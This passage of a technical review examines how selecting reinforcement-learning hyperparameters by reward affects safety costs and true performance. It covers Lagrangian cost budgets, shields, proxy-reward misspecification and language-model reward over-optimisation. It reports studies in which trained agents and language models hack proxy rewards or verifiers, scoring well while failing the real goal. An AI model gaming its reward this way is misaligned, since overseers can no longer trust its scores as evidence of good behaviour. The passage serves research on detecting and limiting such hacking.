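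*Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. The researchers trained 9,600 agents in either MuJoCo or PyBullet, two simulators that compute physical contact differently, and tested each agent in the other. In each transfer direction, they used four algorithms on four tasks, with 100 hyperparameter configurations per algorithm-task pair and three seeds per configuration. For each configuration, they calculated the generalisation gap by subtracting the return in the test simulator from the return in the training simulator. They then used Shapley values, which divide an outcome among its contributing factors, to estimate how much each hyperparameter widened or narrowed the gap.

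High discount factors went with wider gaps for all four algorithms. Low learning rates did too for PPO, A2C and DDPG, while for SAC the learning rate mattered less. From these patterns, the researchers predicted the best and worst configurations, then looked up the most similar ones among those they had trained:

| | Best predicted (A2C) | Worst predicted (SAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0070 | 0.0001 |
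| Discount factor | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Predicted gap | −414 | 1,794 |
| Average gap of similar trained configurations | −133 | 1,224 |

A negative gap means agents scored higher in the new simulator than in the one they trained in. HalfCheetah alone accounts for about two thirds of the total SAC gap, so the averages depend heavily on that task. The similar configurations also came from the data used to make the predictions, so they are not an independent check.

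A small gap is also a poor measure of success. Suppose one agent scores 3,000 in its own simulator and 1,500 in the other, while a second scores 200 and 250. The first has a gap of 1,500 and the second a gap of −50, yet the first scores far higher in both simulators. The score of an agent that learned nothing has little room to fall in a new simulator, and with only 100,000 training steps, agents may have learned little under many configurations. A discount factor of 0.816 makes a reward 20 steps away count for less than 2 per cent of its value, which might limit what an agent learns in any simulator.

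Kong and colleagues therefore show that some settings lose much more return than others after a shift, but they do not show that the settings with the highest training return then perform worse than the others. Since they measured every configuration in both simulators, their data could be used to answer this question for these tasks. This would require selecting the configuration with the highest return in the training simulator and comparing its return in the other simulator with those of the runners-up.

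## Experiments that measure safety costs separately from reward

Theory does not settle whether hyperparameter settings with higher returns also tend to have higher costs. Some researchers in safe reinforcement learning publish the return and cost of every setting they tried. They mostly run these sweeps to learn how sensitive an algorithm is, but anyone can use the same tables to test a selection rule by finding the setting with the highest return and looking up its cost.

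### Training within a cost budget

A constrained method trains an agent to earn the highest return $J_R$ it can while keeping its average cost per episode, $J_C$, within a budget $d$. The most common technique turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price per unit of cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the rule for adjusting the price:

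$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C-d),\ 0\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent's safety cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never goes below zero. It has its own learning rate, $\eta$.

An example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another library, has a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If an episode costs 50, the rule raises the multiplier to $0.001+0.035\times(50-25)=0.876$. To update the policy, the software then combines two advantages:

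$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $A_R$ is the ordinary advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the cost advantage $A_C$ is positive when an action leads to more cost than the policy usually incurs from that position. An action with $A_R=2$ and $A_C=3$ has a combined advantage of about 2.0 under the starting multiplier, so training makes it more likely. Under the new multiplier, its combined advantage is about −0.33, so training makes it less likely. If the agent then cuts its cost to 20, the multiplier drops to 0.701, which reduces the penalty.

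The multiplier settles only when the average cost equals the budget, or when the multiplier is zero and the agent stays under budget. If the method works, most configurations therefore end up with similar costs, and the one with the highest return is the one that performs best at roughly that cost. In the earlier correlation formula, the spread of cost shrinks, so the selected configuration's cost stays near the budget whatever the correlation.

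In practice the multiplier may not settle. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes costs and multipliers that rise and fall throughout training, because the penalty builds up only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit and remains after the agent is back within it. The paper uses a PID controller, a standard engineering tool, to make the penalty also respond to the current size of the overshoot and its trend. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the standard penalty can lag behind a changing policy, because it stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit.

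### Choosing by highest reward in CRAX

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide unusually complete tables of reward and cost for CRAX, a set of simulated robot tasks that run on graphics processors, fast enough to make large hyperparameter sweeps practical. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and trained three seeds per setting, on three tasks at the easiest level. In Point Goal, a small robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and in Point Push it must push a block to a goal. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm must reach a target and incurs a cost whenever any part of it overlaps a hazard. The cost limit is 25 per episode.

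Three of the sweeps on Reacher Reach show how differently the highest-reward rule can turn out:

| Algorithm and hyperparameter | Value | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOSauté, budget discount | 0.95 | 194.4 | 102.2 |
| | 0.99 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| | 0.999 | 34.4 | 11.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, entropy coefficient | 0 | 11.8 | 32.0 |
| | 0.005 | 38.0 | 25.6 |
| | 0.02 | 117.3 | 24.3 |
| P3O, learning rate | 0.0001 | 61.0 | 49.8 |
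| | 0.0005 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| | 0.001 | 83.9 | 22.3 |

PPOSauté includes the remaining cost budget in the agent's observations and penalises the agent for exceeding it. Its budget discount reduces the weight of later costs, as the discount factor does for later rewards, so at 0.95 a cost 60 steps ahead hardly counts. Choosing by reward selects 0.95, and the resulting agents incur four times the cost the budget allows. Their reward is almost as high as that of agents trained by ordinary PPO with no cost limit, which averaged a reward of 205.9 and a cost of 84.8. On Point Goal, the only PPOSauté settings that stayed within budget had negative rewards, so selecting by reward would never choose them.

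With PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the multiplier described above, the same rule selects an entropy coefficient of 0.02. That setting stays within the cost budget, while the setting with the lowest reward exceeds it. An agent that explores too little may learn neither to reach the target nor to keep its arm away from the hazards, so poor learning could explain both the low reward and the high cost.

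P3O raises its penalty by 10 per cent when the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowers it by 10 per cent otherwise. Reward and cost do not rise and fall together across the three learning rates in its sweep. The learning rate with the highest reward, 0.001, keeps cost within the limit, but the one with the second-highest reward incurs twice the allowed cost. If seed noise had added 23 points to the second one's reward, choosing by reward would have selected the least safe of the three.

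Tomilin and colleagues also varied hyperparameters specific to each safety method, such as the multiplier's learning rate. The next table gives the reward and cost of each algorithm's highest-reward setting in that sweep. PPO-PID is PPO-Lagrangian with the PID controller, and FOCOPS bounds the expected cost by restricting each policy update.

| Algorithm | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
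|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.5, cost 24.5 | 39.4, cost 25.1 | 56.8, cost 24.0 |
| PPO-PID | 34.8, cost 28.3 | 38.2, cost 24.6 | 81.2, cost 25.4 |
| P3O | 34.6, cost 25.0 | 63.3, cost 26.2 | 76.5, cost 22.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.9, cost 25.0 | 71.2, cost 24.0 | 131.0, cost 24.1 |
| PPOSauté | 36.9, cost 99.8 | 54.7, cost 84.5 | 194.4, cost 102.2 |

The PPOSauté agents selected for highest reward incur three to four times the budgeted safety cost on every task, while those selected from the other algorithms stay close to the budget. The algorithms differ in whether they keep enforcing the limit when the tuned setting changes. If a new entropy coefficient raises a PPO-Lagrangian agent's safety cost, the multiplier rises in response. Changing PPOSauté's budget discount loosens the limit itself, so training doesn't correct the extra cost.

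Even among the algorithms that enforce the limit, a tiny difference in reward can determine which setting is selected. On Point Goal, the selected PPO-PID setting had a reward of 34.8 and a cost of 28.3, while the default had a reward of 34.6 and a cost of 25.1. Selecting by highest reward therefore increased the cost by 3.2 for a reward gain of only 0.2, which could easily be due to chance with three seeds.

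The sweeps of ordinary hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and discount factor, left out PPOSauté and covered 126 combinations of algorithm, task and setting. The recorded cost exceeded the budget of 25 in 38 of them (30 per cent). Choosing the setting with the highest reward for each of the four algorithms on each of the three tasks gives 12 combinations. Four of these were over budget, so breaches were about as common among them as among all 126. None of the four exceeded the budget by more than 1.4, while eight of the 126 exceeded it by between 1.9 and 24.8. This is only weak evidence that choosing by reward avoids large breaches, because picking a setting at random for each algorithm and task would have avoided all eight about 38 per cent of the time.

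Choosing hyperparameters by reward produced much higher reward in these sweeps. On Point Push, lowering PPO-Lagrangian's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 more than tripled its reward, from 25.3 to 81.2, while the safety cost barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.9. The gains may have been so large because the sweeps started from Brax defaults, which had been tuned for walking robots with no safety limit.

Choosing the algorithm by reward is much riskier. In the main comparison, which used ten seeds per algorithm, ordinary PPO earned the highest reward on six of the eight easiest-level tasks but exceeded the safety cost limit on five of those six. On Point Push, PPO earned a reward of 64.5 and FOCOPS earned 64.3, but PPO's safety cost was 227.7, compared with 24.4 for FOCOPS.

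These costs are for fully trained agents, but every candidate in a search also incurs costs while it learns. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it exceeded the safety budget by the most during training on all but one task. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself, although the finished agents were within the budget. A search that ranks candidates by early reward, as successive halving does, could favour agents that exceed the budget while they learn.

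### How far to trust the CRAX figures

The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent of the mean to either side with only three seeds, and 22 per cent with five, averaged over tasks, algorithms and both measures. Costs look steadier for the algorithms that enforce the limit, since 108 of the 126 recorded costs lie between 23 and 26. Even so, a cost of 25.1 is not evidence that an agent is less safe than one with a cost of 24.9.

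Rewards on Reacher Reach are less reliable. PPOSauté with its default budget discount of 0.99 had a reward of 24.8 and a safety cost of 12.1 in the three-seed sweep, but a reward of 176.6 and a safety cost of 6.2 in the ten-seed comparison. The other four algorithms also had higher rewards on this task in the ten-seed comparison, so a difference in measurement may explain part of the gap. If the ten-seed figures are more accurate, the highest-reward rule still selects a discount of 0.95, but the reward is only about 18 points higher and the safety cost is 16 times as high.

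The researchers varied one hyperparameter at a time, whereas a real search changes several at once and might find combinations for which the enforcement fails. The tasks are simulations, and their designers decided which events count as costs. The budget limits only the average cost, so an agent that averages 24.9 can exceed 25 in many episodes.

### Tuning the strength of the penalty

The risk is greatest when the tuned hyperparameter determines how heavily training penalises unsafe events. A short argument shows why. Fix two multipliers, $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, and suppose that training finds the best policy for each, with returns $R_1$ and $R_2$ and costs $C_1$ and $C_2$. Since each policy is the best under its own multiplier,

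$$R_1-\lambda_1C_1\ \ge\ R_2-\lambda_1C_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2-\lambda_2C_2\ \ge\ R_1-\lambda_2C_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(C_1-C_2)\ge 0$, so the smaller multiplier never leads to a lower cost. The first inequality then gives $R_1-R_2\ge\lambda_1(C_1-C_2)\ge 0$, so the smaller multiplier never leads to a lower return either. If training works perfectly, choosing the multiplier by return therefore selects the weakest penalty among the candidates, unless returns tie.

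Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report an experiment that fits this prediction. Their agents learn from recorded behaviour in simulated driving, flying and walking tasks. On DroneCircle, in which a drone flies round a circle inside a safe zone, they trained agents with the multiplier fixed at each of five values, starting from zero. They rescaled rewards to a common range and divided costs by the budget, so that a cost above 1 breaks the limit. With a budget of five per episode, the results from the weakest penalty to the strongest were:

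| Penalty | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 18.18 |
| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Strongest | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Choosing by highest reward turns the penalty off, and the agent's safety cost reaches 18 times its budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by choosing the fixed penalty multiplier with the fewest violations among those that do not clearly reduce return.

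Chemingui and colleagues' own method adjusts the multiplier during training, and on DroneCircle it earned 0.49 at a cost of 0.23. Adaptation does not remove the problem, because the method still needs a cap on how large the multiplier can become. The researchers compared three caps on eight tasks, with three seeds each. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost:

| Task | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
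|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.28, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.97, 0.06 | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.43, 1.93 | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.33, 0.38 |
| AntRun | 0.34, 1.16 | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.27 |
| BallCircle | 0.82, 7.20 | 0.62, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.01 |
| CarCircle | 0.75, 8.07 | 0.66, 0.11 | 0.57, 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.79, 13.32 | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.37, 0.00 |
| AntCircle | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.04 |

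The cap of 2, the loosest, has the highest reward on all eight tasks but exceeds the cost budget on five. Averaged over the tasks, choosing it over a cap of 5 raises reward from 0.51 to 0.62 and cost from 0.16 to 4.0. On AntRun, choosing by reward selects agents that exceed the budget for a reward gain of only 0.01. On AntCircle, however, the cap of 2 uses only a quarter of the budget, so the stricter caps reduce reward unnecessarily.

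This is the clearest published case in which choosing by return makes agents less safe than another choice from the same candidates would have. The hyperparameter is meant to limit the penalty, so anyone who knew its purpose would probably check the safety cost before lowering it, but an automated search given only hyperparameter values and rewards would not.

### How fast the multiplier moves

The multiplier's learning rate affects the strength of the penalty less directly. According to OmniSafe, setting this rate or the multiplier's starting value too high can lower reward, while setting either too low risks violations. With SafePO's numbers but a learning rate of 0.001, an episode with a cost of 50 raises the multiplier by 0.025, so 35 such updates raise it as much as one update at a rate of 0.035. Until the multiplier grows, the agent collects reward with almost no penalty. A short training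 run could end before the penalty takes effect, and a search by reward would then favour the lower learning rate.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reported that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found that results depend heavily on the multiplier's value, and that how much the cost limit restricts an agent depends on where the limit is set, even within one task. A multiplier tuned for one limit may therefore work badly at another. According to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), both classical and PID Lagrangian methods need retuning for each environment.

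In CRAX, by contrast, a tenfold increase in the rate, from 3 to 30, hardly changed PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Goal or Point Push. (CRAX measures the overshoot per step, so its rates are not comparable with SafePO's.) On Reacher Reach, the highest rate had the lowest reward, 40.6, and the only large breach, with a cost of 28.3. Choosing by highest reward selects the lowest rate, which earned 56.8 with a cost of 24.0. The loss of reward at the highest rate fits OmniSafe's warning, but the rise in cost does not. CRAX did not test rates below 3, where more violations would be expected under that warning.

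The multiplier's learning rate may matter more in some set-ups than in others. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps, which gives even a slowly changing multiplier time to reach a suitable value. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained for only two million steps and set the cost budget to zero. PPO-Lagrangian tended to earn high returns in their experiments but at higher cost rates, which could mean that the penalty was still too weak. Costs cannot be negative, so with a budget of zero the standard update rule can never lower the multiplier. It keeps raising the multiplier unless violations stop completely, and the learning rate largely determines how large the penalty is when training ends.

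Chemingui and colleagues varied a similar setting, the number of policy updates between changes to the multiplier. On DroneCircle, increasing it from 10 to 100 raised reward from 0.49 to 0.58 and cost from 0.23 to 4.87, so choosing by reward would favour the slower schedule. On DroneRun, the same change lowered reward from 0.32 to 0.27 while raising cost from 0.68 to 3.72, so choosing by reward would avoid the higher cost.

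### Shields that let some actions through

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) tested a shield that accepts any action without checking it with probability $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ the shield is always on, and at $\epsilon=1$ the agent is ordinary PPO. The paper tested eight values of $\epsilon$ on two versions of each of three games, with five seeds. In Stars and Pacman the agent must collect stars without touching fire, and in Car Racing it must stay off the grass. Return is averaged over the last 100 episodes, violations are totalled from the start of training, and both are rescaled.

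Yang and colleagues write that raising $\epsilon$ generally improved return and worsened violations, though they describe the effect as not significant. Applying the highest-return rule to their figures gives:

| Game | Highest return | Fewest violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.76, with violations of 0.30 or 0.65 (a tie) | return 0.61, violations 0.00 |
| Stars 2 | 0.50, with violations of 0.89 | return 0.46, violations 0.52 |
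| Pacman 1 | 0.77, with violations of 0.84 | return 0.75, violations 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.56, with violations of 0.82 | return 0.51, violations 0.62 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.88, with violations of 0.47 | the same setting |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.70, with violations of 0.45 | the same setting |

In the second versions of Stars and Pacman, the rule removes the shield altogether, but in both versions of Car Racing it picks the setting with the fewest violations, $\epsilon=0.5$. The shield's sensors detect grass but not the car's speed, so blocking individual actions cannot always keep a fast car on the track. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent has to act a little unsafely in Car Racing to learn.

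The paper's own method softens the shield and adds a penalty for policies that are likely to be unsafe. On four of the six games, the penalty weight with the highest return had a violation figure within 0.04 of the lowest for any weight. The heaviest penalty gave the lowest return on all six games and the most violations on five, perhaps because it left the agents unable to learn the games. The argument that a stronger penalty never raises safety cost depends on perfect training, but a penalty heavy enough to disrupt learning can make an agent both less successful and less safe.

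## Experiments in which the reward is an imperfect proxy

A separate safety cost covers only the harms that someone thought to count. When the reward itself is a flawed measure of the goal, agents that exploit the flaw score well, so their scores don't reveal it. Some researchers therefore train agents on a proxy reward, then score them by the true reward, which is never used in training. As with safety costs, readers can then check the true reward of the agent with the highest proxy reward.

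### Larger networks and longer training

The first systematic experiment of this kind was by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments. In one, the agent drives cars among human-driven traffic. In the others it sets COVID-19 restrictions for a city modelled on Austin, Texas, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment, and recorded whether true reward fell:

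| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No |
| | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
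| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Yes, gradually |

The traffic agent rewarded for average speed shows how the proxy and true rewards can diverge. Smaller networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway by slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car before the merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, but the passengers in the stopped car could not proceed, and the average commute became much longer.

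Whether the insulin case is a failure depends on whose objective is used to judge it. Larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin, so a doctor might prefer their treatment. Pan and colleagues, however, define the true reward as the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, the extra insulin costs more than it saves if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 units.

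In the five cases where true reward fell, choosing network size by proxy reward would tend to pick a large network, even though a smaller one would have earned more true reward. In four of them, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some size, so trying only smaller networks would have given a researcher little warning. But choosing by proxy reward would have worked well in Riverraid with the shooting penalty. Apart from a few agents that exploited a simulator bug, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game's own score.

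Pan and colleagues varied three other settings, each in a single environment. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, but further training raised the proxy at the expense of the true reward, even though larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy. In traffic, they let the agent control its acceleration more precisely, and in the COVID-19 simulation they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information. In both cases proxy reward barely changed while true reward fell, though only slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. A search by proxy reward would neither have favoured these more capable agents nor detected that they were worse.

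Network size and training length are hyperparameters that people routinely tune. Action precision is part of how the agent connects to its environment, though someone could include it in a search, and the testing rate is a property of the simulated city. The study did not compare discount factors, entropy coefficients or clip ranges. Its evidence therefore concerns settings that make an agent more capable, and many hyperparameters have a less clear effect on capability.

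A proxy can fail like this even if it usually agrees with the true reward. The researchers ran 30 episodes with individual agents and correlated the two rewards. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which larger networks had lower true reward. But this correlation is across one agent's episodes, whereas a search compares different agents, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the search will select a good agent. Still, pairs of rewards with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, and the proxy with a negative correlation, average speed at the merge, showed the most.

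If nobody can measure the true reward, a researcher might instead compare a new agent with a smaller, trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested this on 74 agents, of which one team member had judged 38 problematic. Their detectors measured how differently the trusted agent would have acted in the same situations. In the best result, on a traffic task, a detector rated the problematic agent as more unusual than the acceptable one in 89 per cent of pairs. But every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and guessing would score 50.

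### Reward functions fitted to one set of hyperparameters

Designers usually adjust the reward as well as the hyperparameters, and a reward that works with one configuration may fail with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues measured this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

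The training reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. With nine possible values for each number, and with obviously wrong combinations removed, there were 5,196 reward functions. The researchers trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the value of every action, and repeated this with different hyperparameters. They ranked the reward functions by the true score that agents accumulated over 2,000 training episodes, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones:

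| Hyperparameter changed | Values compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| | 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two randomly chosen reward functions keep their order about 53.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 points with a discount factor of 0.8 but 12,600 with 0.99.

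Rankings also changed between algorithms. For 107 reward functions, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of algorithms (PPO, A2C, Q-learning and DDQN, a variant of DQN). The function with the largest gap averaged 232,055 points with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs each. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. A large difference remained, but the gap shrank by nearly half, as the optimiser's curse would predict for an example chosen because its gap was the largest.

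Seed noise probably lowers all these correlations, since each ranking is based on ten runs per function. Some of the 5,196 functions also reward the wrong behaviour, and changing the discount factor can change which behaviour they reward most. Even so, the results suggest that tuning in stages is risky. A designer may choose a reward because it produces a high true score with one discount factor, then let a search change the discount factor. If the search ranks configurations by the designed reward alone, it may select a discount factor that lowers the true score. Booth and colleagues suggest that automated systems might do better to tune the reward and the other settings together.

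They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, spend an hour choosing a reward function, an algorithm and hyperparameters for the same task. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) met the researchers' definition of overfitting, which was that a reward function the person had discarded beat the final one by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with a standard version of any of three algorithms. That threshold is fairly low, at four points per episode, and someone who had discarded three functions had nine chances to meet it. The test also ignored the person's own algorithm and hyperparameters, with which the final choice might have worked best. Some gaps were much larger, though. One participant discarded a function that averaged 138,092 points with DDQN and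 submitted one that averaged 1,031.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in every layout. Most participants set the four reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, and better hyperparameters would only have helped the agent learn this sooner.

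### Automated searches over reward functions

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In iterative reward design, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods and two new ones on 21 simulated robot tasks. Each method had five to ten searches per task, and nearly all the searches trained 40 agents in five rounds of eight.

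Each candidate agent trains on a different reward, so the search needs another measure to rank the agents. Supervised methods use the reward or success signal supplied with the benchmark. Unsupervised methods show frames from a video of the agent to a vision-language model, which rates how fully the agent completed the task. Among the published methods, the supervised method REvolve did best on three of the four task groups, but differences between the others were mostly small.

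The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off, and only four clearly improved benchmark scores. In one of these, the search evaluates the version of an agent that earned the highest return under the agent's own training reward, rather than the final version. Selecting by this proxy helped, perhaps because it avoided versions whose performance had collapsed late in training.

The two new methods differ only in whether they rank candidates by the benchmark's signal or by the vision-language model's rating. They came first and second overall, and the one using the benchmark's signal had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks that separated the methods, compared with three for the other. The developers had tried 24 versions on four tasks before settling on the unsupervised method, which could have inflated its apparent lead, but the two methods kept their places without those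 tasks.

To find out whether higher scores meant better behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark score varied widely:

| Group of tasks | Correlation |
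|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm handles objects) | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot cares for a patient) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.26 |

The answer depends on the task, and for the last two groups it is mostly no. Of 67 humanoid agents, nine earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's success threshold, and the raters rated all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple controllers that earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In Assistax, one agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

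The correlations are all positive, so choosing a higher-scoring agent would still tend to improve completion a little. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale. With so few natural-looking candidates, no selection rule could have improved naturalness much.

The vision-language model has a different weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. For weaker agents, it was about as accurate as people. A search that keeps the top-rated candidate therefore relies on the model where it is least accurate. These comparisons are tentative because both human raters helped write the paper and some tasks are hard to judge from video. The clips also cover a range of scores, so the study does not compare each search's winner with its runners-up.

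### How far to optimise a language model

Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model. Several settings control how hard they optimise this proxy, including the weight of the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model and the number of training steps. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, generate $n$ answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy score.

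Proxy reward is a poor basis for choosing any of these settings. If training works perfectly, the smallest penalty weight always gives the highest proxy reward or ties for it. The argument is the same as for a fixed safety multiplier, with drift in place of cost. The best of 100 answers has an expected proxy score at least as high as the best of ten, and proxy reward usually keeps rising as training continues. A search for the highest proxy reward will therefore tend to choose the most extreme setting the researcher allows, regardless of its true reward.

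Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true reward in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so a large reward model with six billion parameters supplied the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured its distance from the starting model as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With true reward set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

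$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=a/2b$. If the peak were at a distance of 2, or about 148 answers, then according to the formula the best of 1,000 answers would keep 95 per cent of the peak gain and the best of 60,000 would keep 66 per cent. The decline is slow because adding answers moves the distribution only gradually. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers before testing its predictions on up to 60,000.

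Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better results. But a larger agent was no more prone to over-optimisation, unlike in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. True reward peaked at almost the same distance for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so the contrast is suggestive at best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits results from training methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

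The drift penalty had limited benefit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for an eight-billion-parameter model trained on another language model's judgements. The researchers tried no penalty and weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting models hacked the reward to a similar extent. If so, choosing among these weights by something other than proxy reward could not have helped much.

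A strong penalty can also be the wrong choice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies models that earn reward when an automatic check accepts their answers, whether or not the answers are right. In one case, ordinary training had reduced hacking, but raising the penalty weight to 0.3 undid that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty pulls the model back towards the starting model's mix of honest and dishonest successes, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would produce.

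The danger is clearer when reward is used to choose the stopping point. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined, so keeping the highest-scoring version would have meant choosing one from after the decline began. They then had a language model look for undesirable behaviour during training and write penalties for it, which allowed training to continue longer before quality suffered.

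Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the number of answers. They prove, under fairly general conditions, that as $n$ grows the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the best $n$ the hacking threshold. Let $r(u)$ be the true reward of an answer whose proxy score is higher than a share $u$ of all answers. The threshold then satisfies

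$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,\big(1+n\ln u\big)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0$$

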